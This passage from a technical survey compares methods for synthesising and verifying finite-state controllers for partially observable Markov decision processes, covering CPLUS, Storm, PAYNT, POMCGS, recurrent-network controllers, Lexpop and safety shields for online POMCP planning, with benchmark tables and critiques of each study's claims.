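- at threshold 0.2, the seven-card removed game and the eight-card added game, also with a forced guess.

Storm's certified value exceeds the threshold in all nine cases, and in 40 of the 47 cases overall, including all 35 that CPLUS solved. On the grids, where Storm always fails, PAYNT solved at least as many boards as CPLUS at every size and threshold. PAYNT solved every board in all but one group, and CPLUS solved none of the boards in that group.

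If the user needs a deterministic controller, CPLUS is the only tool with a solution for two of the hallways, because Chakraborty and colleagues report that Storm's hallway policies are randomised. The missing deadline also matters, since nothing shows that Storm's policies would meet it.

CPLUS with Storm's policy as the oracle solved 38 of the 47, three more than with DESPOT. But Storm's policy alone was already good enough in those three, so the benefit of this variant is a smaller controller. For the eight-card game, Storm explored 9.2 million beliefs, and CPLUS returned a controller with 68 nodes. A controller that small is useful if it has to run on a small device or be read by a person.

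Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that no single approach dominates and that CPLUS belongs in a portfolio, a set of tools that a user runs side by side. The first claim is right, because the ranking depends on the problem. PAYNT wins on the grids, but only Storm solves the five-card added game with a deadline. In contrast to the grid results, *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) describes switching from PAYNT to Storm because PAYNT's search for memoryless controllers performed unsatisfactorily.

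The second half has less support. A tool is worth adding to a portfolio if it solves problems the others can't or is faster. For example, *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* reports that SMPMC and an extended PAYNT solved equally many problems where one controller has to work for several models. Each solved 16 that the other couldn't, so having both tools is clearly better than having one. CPLUS with DESPOT solved no problem that Storm and PAYNT both missed.

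It has one clear win on speed and size. For the added three-card game with a forced guess, it produced a 12-node controller in 9 seconds, while Storm took 183 seconds and explored 47,908 beliefs. Naming the first card drawn wins this game with probability at most 0.5, so the solution needs memory. The comparison is uneven, though, because Storm certified 0.64 when only 0.5 was needed. The CPLUS variant that uses Storm's policy finished in 12 seconds, so either a much shorter exploration gave a usable policy or the reported time leaves out the exploration.

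The counterexamples were also needed less often than the design suggests. In 25 of the 35 successes with DESPOT, the first proposal passed the check. The loop was needed mainly for the hallways and some of the larger card games, where it took up to nine rounds.

### Three kinds of speed

The times above are for synthesis, which runs once, before deployment. For CPLUS, they range from about a second to nine minutes and include the planner's calls, the learning and the checks.

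The study doesn't separately report checking time, the time Storm needs to check one finished controller, but the total run times give upper limits. In the four-card added game, CPLUS with Storm's policy went through 19 proposals in 184 seconds, so a check took less than ten seconds on average. Whole runs with one check finished in as little as 1.5 seconds. Exploring beliefs is much slower than such a check. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial on the tool, notes that verifying a small POMDP takes significantly longer than verifying its underlying MDP. In the three-card game, the product chain of the 12-node controller has at most 372 states, compared with Storm's 47,908 beliefs.

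Decision time is the time needed to choose each action while the system is running. For a finite-state controller, this is one table lookup, however long the controller took to find. At the one second per action that its developers allowed, DESPOT would need 100 seconds for a run of 100 steps. Its total decision time would therefore exceed the 139 seconds spent on the hallway controller during the second run. Storm's policy can also run as a lookup, but its table may be very large.

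Slow synthesis can therefore be worthwhile for a system that runs often or has to react within milliseconds, but it is a poor choice for a task that happens once, unless the user mainly wants the guarantee.

### Gaps in the evidence

All the models are small. The largest grid has 400 cells, and no other model has more than 356 states. The study therefore doesn't test the huge models that sampling-based planners are designed for. CPLUS could not handle models that large, because Storm has to build the product chain explicitly, but model checkers can handle chains with millions of states. The study doesn't show whether DESPOT's advantage would appear on models with between a few hundred and a few million states. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing model-based methods scale poorly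 with model size. If so, a planner would be most useful as an oracle on larger models.

The single discount factor matters most for the grids, where failures can come late. A run with $\lambda=0.99$ or 0.999 would show whether the planner's scoring caused the missed boards.

The study also reports that a CPLUS controller beats the threshold, but not by how much. In the five-card removed game with a deadline, Storm's policy succeeds with probability 0.85, and the probability for the 118-node CPLUS controller might be close to that or barely above 0.5. Storm computes this probability at every check, so the study could have reported it without extra computation. The tables also don't show how much the results vary between runs, although DESPOT's answers depend on random samples.

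CPLUS is a Python prototype compared here with mature tools, and a better implementation would probably run faster. That would help in cases where CPLUS ran out of time, such as the larger card games, but not in runs where DESPOT agreed with a controller that Storm had rejected.

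## Other routes from samples to a finite controller

CPLUS queries a planner about one history at a time, and Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on models with a few hundred states. Other methods that turn simulated runs into a finite controller have been used on models with up to millions of states. Some merge nodes of the planner's search tree that have nearly the same belief, which makes the tree finite. Others train a neural network as the policy and then build a small controller that imitates it.

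### Folding the search tree into a graph

POMCP keeps a separate node for every history, even when two histories lead to the same belief. In the missing-card game, "card 1 drawn once" and "card 1 drawn twice" are different nodes, so POMCP solves the same problem repeatedly. Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search (POMCGS; You et al.) avoids this by letting edges lead back to earlier nodes. The result is a finite-state controller in which each node has one action and the observation determines the next node.

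POMCGS first solves the underlying MDP, which gives an optimistic value for every state. It then creates a node for the initial belief and simulates runs, 1,000 per round:

1. Draw a state from the initial belief and start at the first node.
2. In each node, choose an action with POMCP's UCB rule.
3. If the node has tried this action before, simulate one step, follow the edge for the resulting observation and continue. At the end of the run, update the averages along its path.
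4. If the action is new to the node, simulate it 5,000 or 10,000 times from the node's particles and sort the resulting states by observation. Each group is an estimate of one possible next belief.
5. For each group, look for a node whose belief is at most $\xi$ away. If there is one, add an edge to it. Otherwise create a new node and give it a first value from the solved MDP.

The distance in the last step is the L1 distance, $\sum_s|b(s)-b'(s)|$. It is 0 for identical beliefs and 2 for beliefs with no state in common. The fourth step matters because a new POMCP node contains a single particle, which is not enough to compare beliefs.

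In the card game, the estimated beliefs after the first and second draws of card 1 typically differ by about 0.02. This is below $\xi=0.1$, so the edge leads back to the same node, giving the "draw, stay" entry in the four-node table.

Merging also makes infinite belief spaces finite. In the duplicate-card game, a player who has seen only card 1 believes that it is the duplicate with probability 0.5, 0.667, 0.8, 0.889, 0.941 and 0.970 after one to six draws. The last two beliefs are 0.057 apart, and merging them means that every card 1 after the fifth leads back to the fifth node.

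The lever machine, for which Storm's plain cut-offs gave a bound of 0, is an easy case. With exact beliefs and $\xi=0.1$, the belief after six safe steps is within 0.09 of the belief after four, and the right push is the same in both. The graph closes with six nodes, and a controller that alternates on them is safe with probability 1/2, which is the best possible. CPLUS could do the same with two nodes, because it merges histories after which the planner acts alike, and the right push doesn't depend on how likely a fault is. POMCGS merges histories with similar beliefs, so it may keep separate nodes that take the same actions.

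Merging introduces error because a node keeps the belief it had when POMCGS created it. If a run arrives with a different belief, the search ignores the difference. For a fixed continuation, the error in the probability of success is at most half the L1 distance between the two beliefs, or 0.05 per merge for $\xi=0.1$. These errors can add up along a run. With a discount factor $\lambda$ and scores between 0 and 1, the total is at most $\frac{\xi}{2}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$. For $\xi=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.95$, this bound is 0.95, close to the maximum possible error of 1. Without discounting, this argument gives no useful bound. The graph also has a maximum size, and once it is full, POMCGS links each new belief to the nearest node, however far away that is.

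### Scores on large models

The forerunner of POMCGS is Monte Carlo value iteration (MCVI), which Haoyu Bai, David Hsu and colleagues published in 2010. It also grows a policy graph from simulations. To add a node for a belief, it simulates each action and, for each resulting observation, tests which existing node is best to continue from. MCVI doesn't merge beliefs, and every addition requires simulating the whole graph again. Yang You and colleagues observed that, under a fixed time limit, its results on large problems get worse as the required planning horizon grows.

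They compared both methods with DESPOT and with SARSOP, an established solver that computes its policy in advance from an explicit model. The two graph methods need only a simulator. Higher scores are better, and a dash means that the solver could not run:

| Problem | States | POMCGS | MCVI | SARSOP | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock Sample, 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 12,544 | 21.13 | 19.36 | 21.45 | 21.08 |
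| Rock Sample, 11 × 11 grid, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 19.24 | 18.09 | 21.56 | 20.55 |
| Rock Sample, 15 × 15 grid, 15 rocks | 7.4 million | 16.28 | 13.70 | – | 18.32 |
| Laser Tag | a few thousand | −19.42 | – | – | −9.14 |

On the largest Rock Sample grid, POMCGS scores about 11% less than DESPOT, a gap of 2.04. The standard error of the POMCGS score is 1.44, so the gap could be partly chance. POMCGS had six hours to compute its controller and DESPOT had three seconds per step, so DESPOT uses more computing time in total after about 7,200 steps.

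POMCGS clearly fails on Laser Tag, where it scores barely better than a robot that moves forever without catching its target. In the usual version of the game, every move has a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.95, so such a robot scores −20. The robot's range finder measures eight distances, which gives about 1.5 million possible observations. DESPOT only has to react to the observation that occurs, but a controller computed in advance needs an edge for every possible one. POMCGS groups the observations with a standard clustering method, using five clusters for this problem. You et al. suspect that the clusters or the merged nodes hide distinctions that the robot needs.

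Continuous observations don't always cause trouble. With a cleaning robot that measures one distance, POMCGS scored 0.79 and the online planner POMCPOW scored 0.73. With a similar robot that only detects collisions, POMCGS scored 0.31 and POMCPOW scored −0.41. You et al. saw fewer runs there in which POMCGS drove the robot to the wrong target, and suggest that it helps never to plan from only a few particles.

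Raising the threshold $\xi$ from 0.1 to 0.3 on the smallest Rock Sample problem made the search converge in fewer rounds but produced a worse controller. You et al. used 0.3 for the largest problems.

### From estimated bounds to a checked value

POMCGS stops when an upper and a lower bound on its controller's value are within 0.01 of each other, or when time runs out. Both bounds are averages over 100,000 simulated runs. When a run reaches a node with fewer than 50 visits, it ends. The upper bound then adds the value of the underlying MDP, and the lower bound adds the value of a blind policy that repeats one action forever.

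For a fixed controller and a fixed number of steps, 100,000 runs give an estimated probability of success within 0.0043 of the true one, with 95% confidence. But if a disaster has probability one in a million, there is a 90% chance that no run contains it. The simulation also stops once discounting has made the rest of a run negligible. With $\lambda=0.95$ and the safety reward used for CPLUS, that happens after 149 steps, so the simulation misses a failure at step 200.

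A model checker has neither problem, but it requires two things that POMCGS doesn't always provide. The first is an explicit list of transition probabilities, whereas POMCGS needs only a simulator. The second is a closed graph, in which every reachable node has an action and an edge for every possible observation. Adding one node that repeats the blind policy's action can close the graph. Alternatively, the checker can treat every open leaf as a failure, which gives a sound lower bound on safety. You et al. also suggest letting an online planner take over at the leaves. The checker can then prove only that lower bound, because the planner's later choices are not part of the controller.

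The size of the product chain need not be an obstacle, even for the largest Rock Sample grid. The robot's position is always known, and beliefs with different positions are at distance 2, so POMCGS doesn't merge them unless the graph is full. If the graph never fills, each node is paired with at most $2^{15}=32,768$ states, one for each combination of good and bad rocks. A controller with 1,000 nodes then gives at most 33 million pairs.

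You et al. have not proved that POMCGS converges to the best policy and call this an open question. The results of Lim et al. carry over to planners that build a tree on weighted particles, but POMCGS differs from them by merging nodes and grouping observations in advance.

### When a short memory is enough

Merging is safe if the distant past hardly matters. Theorists have found that this holds if the sensors reveal enough about the current state, or if the effect of the system's earlier states fades over time.

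Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, study the first condition. They call a POMDP observable with constant $\kappa>0$ if, for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

$$\sum_z\bigl|P(z\mid b)-P(z\mid b')\bigr|\ \ge\ \kappa\sum_s\bigl|b(s)-b'(s)\bigr|,$$

where $P(z\mid b)$ is the probability of observing $z$ if the state has distribution $b$. Different beliefs must therefore predict noticeably different observations. A sensor that reports the true state half of the time and a random state otherwise has $\kappa=1/2$. The condition puts no restriction on the transitions.

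Suppose a controller remembers only the last $t$ actions and observations. It assumes that all states were equally likely before that and uses Bayes' rule to update this belief with what it remembers. Golowich and colleagues prove that the expected L1 distance between this approximate belief and the true one shrinks exponentially with $t$. A window whose length grows with the logarithm of the problem size is therefore enough for a nearly optimal policy. Their planning algorithm computes such a policy in quasipolynomial time, meaning that the exponent grows only logarithmically. The policy is a finite-state controller with one node for each combination of time step and possible window. With four actions and ten observations, a window of three steps gives 64,000 nodes per time step.

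The constants in the proof are far too large for practical use. Each step multiplies the error measure by at most $1-\kappa^4/2^{40}$. With 100 states and $\kappa=1/2$, guaranteeing an average distance of 0.04 requires a window of about 160 trillion steps.

The result also justifies merging only on average. Golowich and colleagues give an example of an observable POMDP in which no small set of beliefs comes close to every reachable belief. POMCGS creates a new node whenever a belief is more than $\xi$ away from all those already in the graph, so the theorem doesn't limit the graph's size. A window controller avoids this problem by allowing a bad approximation after a few unlikely histories.

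Golowich and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can be substantially faster than theirs, for instance polynomial, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted this hypothesis in October 2026, according to "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science" (The New York Times, 2026). "The Exponential Time Refutation" (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) adds that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and Anthropic posted its own refutation in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026). The planning algorithm is unaffected, but the hardness proof no longer rules out a faster one. The refutation doesn't supply a faster one, because the hardness proof translates 3-SAT problems into planning problems, not the reverse. The paper's second hardness result, that planning remains hard when the only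 requirement is that every two states produce different observations, relied on the same hypothesis.

Kara and Yüksel study the second condition, that the system forgets, in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020). They measure forgetting with the Dobrushin coefficient $\delta$, the smallest overlap between the distributions that two different states lead to. Let $\delta_T$ be this coefficient for the transitions (the smallest over all actions) and $\delta_Q$ for the observations. Then $\delta_T=1$ if every action moves all states to the same distribution, and $\delta_T=0$ if some action moves two states to distributions with no overlap. The expected error of the belief after $n$ steps is at most $2\alpha^n$, where $\alpha=(1-\delta_T)(2-\delta_Q)$. If $\alpha<1$, the loss from using a window shrinks exponentially with its length. As *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning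 for POMDPs* (2021) explains, this method amounts to replacing each belief with the nearest one from a finite set, so it is also a form of belief merging.

This second condition can't hold for a useful safety problem in which bad states are final. A final bad state leads only to itself, so the overlap between its next-state distribution and another state's is the probability that the other state enters it in the next step. If $\delta_T$ is positive, every action in every state has at least probability $\delta_T$ of entering the bad state, and the system is certain to fail eventually. If some action carries no such risk, $\delta_T=0$ and $\alpha\ge1$, so the bound never shrinks.

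The first condition is compatible with safety, but it requires at least as many observations as states. The hallway has 154 states and four observations, so it doesn't meet the condition. A short window can't work there, because the robot sees the same thing after ten steps to the right as after forty. Rock Sample has three observations and up to 7.4 million states, yet POMCGS does well on it. The benchmarks are outside the cases where the theory guarantees that merging works.

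### Neural policies with a hand-made memory

Good actions can also come from a recurrent neural network instead of a planner. The network reads observations one at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, as memory. It can learn a policy for a large POMDP from simulated runs, but its hidden state has far too many possible values for a model checker to enumerate.

In 2019, Carr, Jansen and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked around this with a loop:

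1. Solve the underlying MDP and simulate its policy to get sequences of observations and actions.
2. Train the network to predict the action from the observations.
3. Choose by hand when the controller changes its memory node, for example whenever an observation repeats, and read the actions for each node and observation from the network.
4. Check the controller with PRISM or Storm.
5. If it fails, collect the states from which the risk is high, improve the action choices there with a small optimisation problem, generate new sequences from these states and train again.

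On a grid with a moving obstacle and about four million states, the controller reached its target safely with probability 0.95 after seven hours of computation, using training sequences from a smaller grid. PRISM's own POMDP method ran out of memory on much smaller grids. On a grid with 1,088 states, where PRISM certified that a probability of 0.93 is achievable, the loop reached 0.82 with a controller without memory and 0.92 with one that had four memory nodes.

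The weakness of this method is that its teacher sees the state and so never needs to look for information. In the missing-card game, a fully informed player draws once and names the missing card. A network that imitates this player draws once and picks one of the other two cards, so it wins half of its games, although it could win all of them by drawing again. Carr and colleagues had the same problem on Rock Sample, where the training sequences never contained the action that tests a rock.

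Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, replaced the hand-made memory by inserting a small extra network that compresses the hidden state to a few values, each −1, 0 or 1. With $B$ such values there are at most $3^B$ memory nodes, and simulated runs show which nodes occur and how they follow each other. On the largest maze, the extracted controller had five nodes and an expected cost of 23.02, while the hand-made version had eleven nodes and a cost of 100.21. According to the abstract, the results are within 2% of the optimum, but the paper also reports a cost of 13.29 where the best possible is 12.04.

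When the check fails, their method measures how random the controller's choices are in the critical states to determine whether the network needs more training or the controller needs more memory. Nearly uniform choices suggest that the network has not learned what to do there, so the method gives it more data. Firm but wrong choices suggest that one node covers situations that need different actions, so the method adds nodes to the controller. The test can mislead, because a controller with little memory sometimes benefits from choosing at random.

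Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) combine these steps in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* and report results on models with up to millions of states. They also find that beyond some size, extra memory nodes hardly raise the probability of success but still lengthen the check. Every accepted controller is verified, but the loop may never find one, even if one exists.

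### Lexpop: learning from reward, then checking

Hudák and colleagues train without the fully informed teacher. Their method, Lexpop, trains a recurrent network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps using trial runs of that policy. Because the network learns from reward under partial observation, it can learn to gather information when that increases reward. Storm reads the model file, and a fast simulator built from the resulting tables runs 256 copies of the system in parallel.

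Here too, training uses discounted rewards although the goal is undiscounted. Hudák and colleagues settled on a discount factor of 0.995, because the best solution changed significantly at 0.99 and training became unstable at 0.999. They also give no penalty for failure, because penalties usually made the policies too cautious. These choices affect how good the policy is, but Storm still computes its final value for the original goal.

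After training, the network produces about a million steps of observations and actions, and Lexpop builds a controller from them in one of two ways. The first uses Alergia, an algorithm for learning automata from recorded data, which arranges the sequences in a tree and merges nodes if a statistical test finds no significant difference in the actions that follow. The second trains another neural network, called SIG, to imitate the first network. SIG's memory can take only a fixed number of values, so Lexpop can record SIG's action and next memory value for every combination of memory value and observation. The resulting controllers may choose actions and next nodes at random, so a pair in the product chain can have more successors than for a deterministic controller, but the checking works as before.

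The table compares Lexpop with SAYNT, which combines Storm and PAYNT. Each had about 30 minutes. The values for the network come from simulation, and the values for the controllers are exact. Lexpop's figures are averages over the middle half of ten runs.

| Model | States | Goal | SAYNT | Network | Controller from Alergia | Controller from SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | high | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
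| rocks-16 | 11,000 | low | 36.91 | 48.17 | 51.49 | 48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | low | 10.45 | 7.36 | 8.07 | 7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | low | 16.12 | 12.56 | 13.76 | 12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | high | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | high | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | high | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

On the five models with 17,000 states or more, all ten runs beat SAYNT, since the reported significance level of 0.00098 is $1/2^{10}$. Hudák and colleagues explain that on the largest models SAYNT mostly relies on an initial policy without memory and doesn't improve on it over time. The SIG controllers have only three nodes, so their advantage comes more from better actions than from a large memory.

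SAYNT again beats all ten runs on rocks-16. Most of the gap comes from training. The network is already 11.26 worse than SAYNT, and turning it into a SIG controller adds another 0.53. Extraction with Alergia adds 3.32. On the other models, the SIG controllers perform close to the network. The largest loss in success probability is 0.03, on the drone model. On maze-10, the loss turns a small lead over SAYNT into a tie.

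### Checking afterwards or in a loop

For a single model, Lexpop runs training, extraction and checking once. If the goal on evade-n17 were a probability above 0.9, Storm would compute 0.84, and Lexpop would have no step that uses this result to improve the controller. The user could train longer, allow more nodes or restart with a different random seed. Lexpop doesn't use the failing paths, which CPLUS needs to enlarge its controller. Carr and colleagues' loop is in between because it uses the critical states to produce training data, but a round of training may not improve the controller.

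CPLUS needs a learning table for its corrections, and this table grows quickly with the number of observations. The model evade-n17 has about 158,000 observations, so even a single-node controller would need a table with 25 billion entries, although many would represent impossible histories. Lexpop's SIG network handles the same model with three nodes. No published test compares the two methods on the same problem, and Hudák and colleagues could not run Carr and colleagues' method.

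The two ideas could be combined by using a trained network as CPLUS's oracle. A network that always takes its most probable action gives consistent answers and needs no search at each query. Its policy is also regular in the strict sense, because its memory is finite. Lexpop's network, for example, stores 64 numbers, which gives at most $2^{2048}$ memory states if each number has 32 bits. The completeness theorem for CPLUS would therefore apply if the network's policy is safe enough, although the bound on the number of rounds is useless in practice. The size of the table would still limit this approach to models with few observations.

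## Running the planner online behind a checked shield

CPLUS, POMCGS and Lexpop produce a finite controller before deployment and don't use the planner or network afterwards. With a shield, the planner runs during deployment. A formal analysis done beforehand produces a filter that removes unsafe actions at every step, and POMCP or another planner chooses freely among the rest. The planner's policy doesn't have to be regular, and nobody has to build a product chain. However, the safety requirement is stricter, because the established shields for POMDPs guarantee safety with probability 1 and can't work with a threshold such as 0.9.

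### Computing the safe belief supports

The support of a belief is the set of states with positive probability. Safety with probability 1 depends only on this set, so Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, replace the infinite belief MDP with a finite model whose states are supports. For each support and action, they collect all possible next states and group them by observation. Each group is a possible next support.

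The missing-card game has twelve supports, one for each belief. The duplicate-card game with three cards has infinitely many beliefs but at most 24 supports.

A support is winning if some policy reaches the target from it with probability 1 and enters a bad state with probability 0. When only safety matters, an elimination procedure finds the winning supports. It starts with all supports that contain no bad state, deletes each one where every action could lead outside the remaining set, and repeats until nothing changes. For a reach-avoid goal, each remaining support also needs a path to the target along which no action can lead out of the set. The remaining supports form the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if every possible next support lies in it.

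In the missing-card game, every support except "lost" is winning. After one draw, either of the two unseen cards could be the missing one, so any guess might lose and the shield allows only another draw. Once the player has seen two different cards, the shield also allows the correct guess.

The number of supports can grow exponentially with the number of states. One of the test mazes has 65 states, most of which look alike, and about $2.9\times10^{17}$ supports. When Junges and colleagues gave Storm a compact description of the support model, it ran out of memory on this maze. Their faster method searches for simple policies with a logic solver:

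1. Find a policy without memory that wins from some support.
2. Record the supports it wins from, and add a "shortcut" action that hands over to this policy. The shortcut counts as a success from a recorded support and as a failure from anywhere else.
3. Search again with the shortcut available, and stop when the solver finds no new winning support.

A small maze from the paper shows why shortcuts help. Three cells look the same, but the target lies south of the middle one and traps lie south of the outer two. A robot that might be in either outer cell has to go north, but later, in the middle cell, it has to go south, and no memoryless policy can do both. With a shortcut, the robot goes north and then switches to a policy that the solver has already found.

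For the 65-state maze, this method found a region of about $3.8\times10^{14}$ supports in 30 seconds. Every subset of a winning support is also winning, so the method needs to store only the largest ones. The search may miss some winning supports, in which case the shield is still safe but blocks more actions than necessary.

### Safety is unconditional, progress is not

A policy that uses only allowed actions never enters a bad state, but it may never reach the target. Junges and colleagues prove that it does if it is fair, meaning that it keeps trying every allowed action in any support that keeps coming up. A policy that picks randomly among the allowed actions is fair. The shield also permits unfair policies, such as drawing cards forever.

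*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) combines these shields with POMCP. Sheng et al. write that an agent that stays in the winning region is sure to meet the whole reach-avoid goal. That claim is too strong, because POMCP takes the action with the best estimate and so need not be fair. A large reward for reaching the target usually leads it there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

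### Four ways to shield POMCP

In one example, a robot moves on a six-by-six grid with four rooms. Each move takes it one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. After one move east from the corner, it could be in the second or third cell of the top row. A second move east could take it to the fifth cell, which contains an obstacle, so the shield blocks that move. In one run, POMCP without a shield made this move and hit the obstacle.

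Sheng and colleagues apply the shield either before or during the search. With prior pruning, they first test each action at the root of the search tree. They simulate the action from every particle, collect the resulting states, and remove the action if these states form a support outside the winning region. With on-the-fly backtracking, they run this test throughout the simulated runs and cut off a branch as soon as its particles form a support outside the region.

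Testing the root action is enough for safety, because the robot carries out only that action before planning again. The tests deeper in the tree improve the estimates. Without them, a simulated run may pass through a bad state and still collect the reward at the target, so the planner may choose a route that the shield will later block.

The other choice is between one shield for the whole model and a factored shield made of several parts. In the grid example, each room becomes a small model, and the cells just outside it are end points. The computation starts with the room that contains the target. That room's winning region determines which exits from the neighbouring rooms are safe, and those exits become the neighbouring rooms' targets. Whenever a room's targets change, the program recomputes its winning region and passes the result to its neighbours.

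Factoring can lose winning supports. In another grid, a robot just inside the second room risks hitting an obstacle if it goes east or south. Its safe option is to step back into the first room and try again until a double move carries it past the dangerous spot. This works with probability 1, so the whole-model shield allows it. The factored computation accepts the first room's cells only if the second room's cell is already known to be safe, and accepts the second room's cell only if the first room's cells are already known to be safe. It therefore accepts neither, and the factored shield excludes the position.

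Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, also build shields from parts, for learning agents. They compute a shield for each part of the model separately and allow only the actions that all the shields permit. On a pursuit task with 9,690 states, this cut the computation time from 1,861 seconds to 450. On a version with 49,235 states it took 4,601 seconds, while computing a single shield for the whole model timed out. They prove that no permitted action leads to a bad state, but the proof doesn't rule out cases where no action is permitted. For example, if the robot could be in either of two parts, and one shield permits only "left" and the other only "right", no action remains.

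### Measured safety and run time

Sheng and colleagues tested three kinds of problem: mazes with obstacles, a rover that has to refuel, and a robot that must avoid collecting bad rocks. POMCP ran 40,000 simulations per step, and each figure is an average over ten runs. Reaching the target adds 1,000 to the reward, and each step usually subtracts 1. A dash means the program had not finished computing the winning region after an hour.

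| Problem | States | Unsafe visits per run, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, whole-model shield, every simulated step | Return, factored shield, root only | Return, factored shield, every simulated step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 9 | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 962 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuel 6, 8 | 272 | 20.4 | 861 | 940 | 913 | 918 |
| Refuel 9, 6 | 470 | 40.0 | 742 | 905 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel 12, 8 | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | – | −248 | 934 |
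| Rocks 8, 4 | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013 | – | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks 9, 6 | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 | – | −119 | 540 |

None of the 300 shielded runs, across all problems and variants, visited an unsafe state. By themselves, these runs show only that the average risk is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety. The comparison with unshielded POMCP overstates the shield's advantage, because the penalty is only 5 for hitting an obstacle in the mazes and 20 for a bad rock. Penalties this small give a planner that maximises reward little reason to avoid either.

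The number of states is a poor predictor of how hard a shield is to compute. The whole-model method failed on a refuelling problem with 1,081 states but succeeded on a rock problem with 4,157. Factored shields worked on every problem, including the one with 1.2 million states.

The shield doesn't guarantee progress toward the goal. When it pruned actions only at the root, the average return on the two larger refuelling problems was about −250. Each step lowers the return by 1 to 3, so most of these runs probably never reached the target. Checking every simulated step against the shield raised the return on the larger of the two problems to 934. On the largest rock problem, the better of the factored shields still achieved only about half the return of unshielded POMCP.

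Sheng and colleagues describe the added planning time as negligible. On the largest rock problem, shielding raised planning time from 0.87 to 1.40 seconds per step, and on Obstacle 9 the whole-model shield raised it from 0.13 to as much as 0.32 seconds. On the refuelling problems, shielded planning was often faster because the search tree was smaller.

### A missing particle makes the shield too lenient

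The winning region is defined over exact belief supports, but POMCP's particles only sample the support. If they miss a possible state, the shield tests a set that is too small. Since every subset of a winning support is also winning, missing particles can make the shield allow an action it should block, but never block one it should allow.

Sheng and colleagues began with 10,000 particles. Even that many can miss a rare state, and the simulator can also fail to produce a rare next state. They acknowledge the problem for prior pruning and say that a large enough particle set solves it. Their correctness argument for on-the-fly backtracking doesn't mention the problem, although that method also relies on particles.

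A system can avoid the problem by tracking the support exactly alongside the particles, as Carr and colleagues do. This needs only the list of possible transitions. For the rock problem with 1.2 million states, storing the support at one bit per state takes 150 kilobytes, and each update goes through at most 18 million transitions. If the root test uses the exact support, the safety proof applies again, however poor the particles are. The proof still assumes that the list contains every transition the real system can make.

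### Symbolic advice for fully visible systems

Work on combining tree search with logical constraints began with systems whose state is visible. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin (2020), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs*, let the user write advice as a logical formula about paths, such as "Pac-Man never touches a ghost". Selection advice removes actions from the search tree. Simulation advice restricts the random runs used to estimate a new node's value to those that satisfy the formula.

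The selection advice accepts an action if Pac-Man has a safe reply to every possible move of the ghosts, then to every move they could make after that, and so on for a fixed number of steps. A solver for formulas with alternating "for all" and "there exists" tests this during the search without enumerating the states. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that the search still converges to the best value if the selection advice can always be followed and never excludes the best actions.

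The test used a grid with about $10^{16}$ states and four ghosts that move at random. Over 100 games, plain tree search won 17%, selection advice alone raised this to 25%, simulation advice alone to 71%, and both together to 85%. Human players won 44%. Selection advice, which blocks unsafe moves, therefore helped much less than simulation advice, which only improves the estimates. This fits the POMCP results. Search with both kinds of advice took about three times as long as plain search, but giving plain search the same time raised its win rate only to 26%.

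This is weaker than a shield because the solver looked only three steps ahead, and the program dropped the advice for any step where the solver found no safe move. Pac-Man still lost 15% of the games. Several ghosts can sometimes trap him whatever he does, so no method can guarantee safety with probability 1.

Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023), in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, replaced the yes-or-no test with probabilities. For each move, Storm computes the best achievable probability of avoiding the ghosts for the next eight steps. The search keeps only moves whose probability is close to the highest, so at least one move always remains. Ignoring the food reduces the model from $10^{16}$ to $10^7$ states.

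These computations are slow, so the team trained a neural network to imitate them. After each round of training, they simulated games with the network and added the states where its values differed from Storm's by more than 0.2 to the training data. After five rounds, a player following the network stayed safe for 300 steps in 58% of games, compared with 70% for the policy computed by Storm. With a network trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples, the player stayed safe in only 18%. On Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes, the exact policy won 93% of games and the network that imitated it won 81%. The network is fast, but it can be wrong in any state, and simulated games can only estimate how often it is.

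### Rules learned from the planner's own behaviour

Some shields come with no proof. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) starts from a template written by an expert, such as "move fast if the probability that the path is clear is at least $x$". The expert can add firm limits, such as $x \geq 0.9$. A solver then chooses $x$ so that the rule agrees with as many steps as possible in recorded POMCP runs. In one illustration the result is 93.4%. At run time, the shield blocks actions that break the rule.

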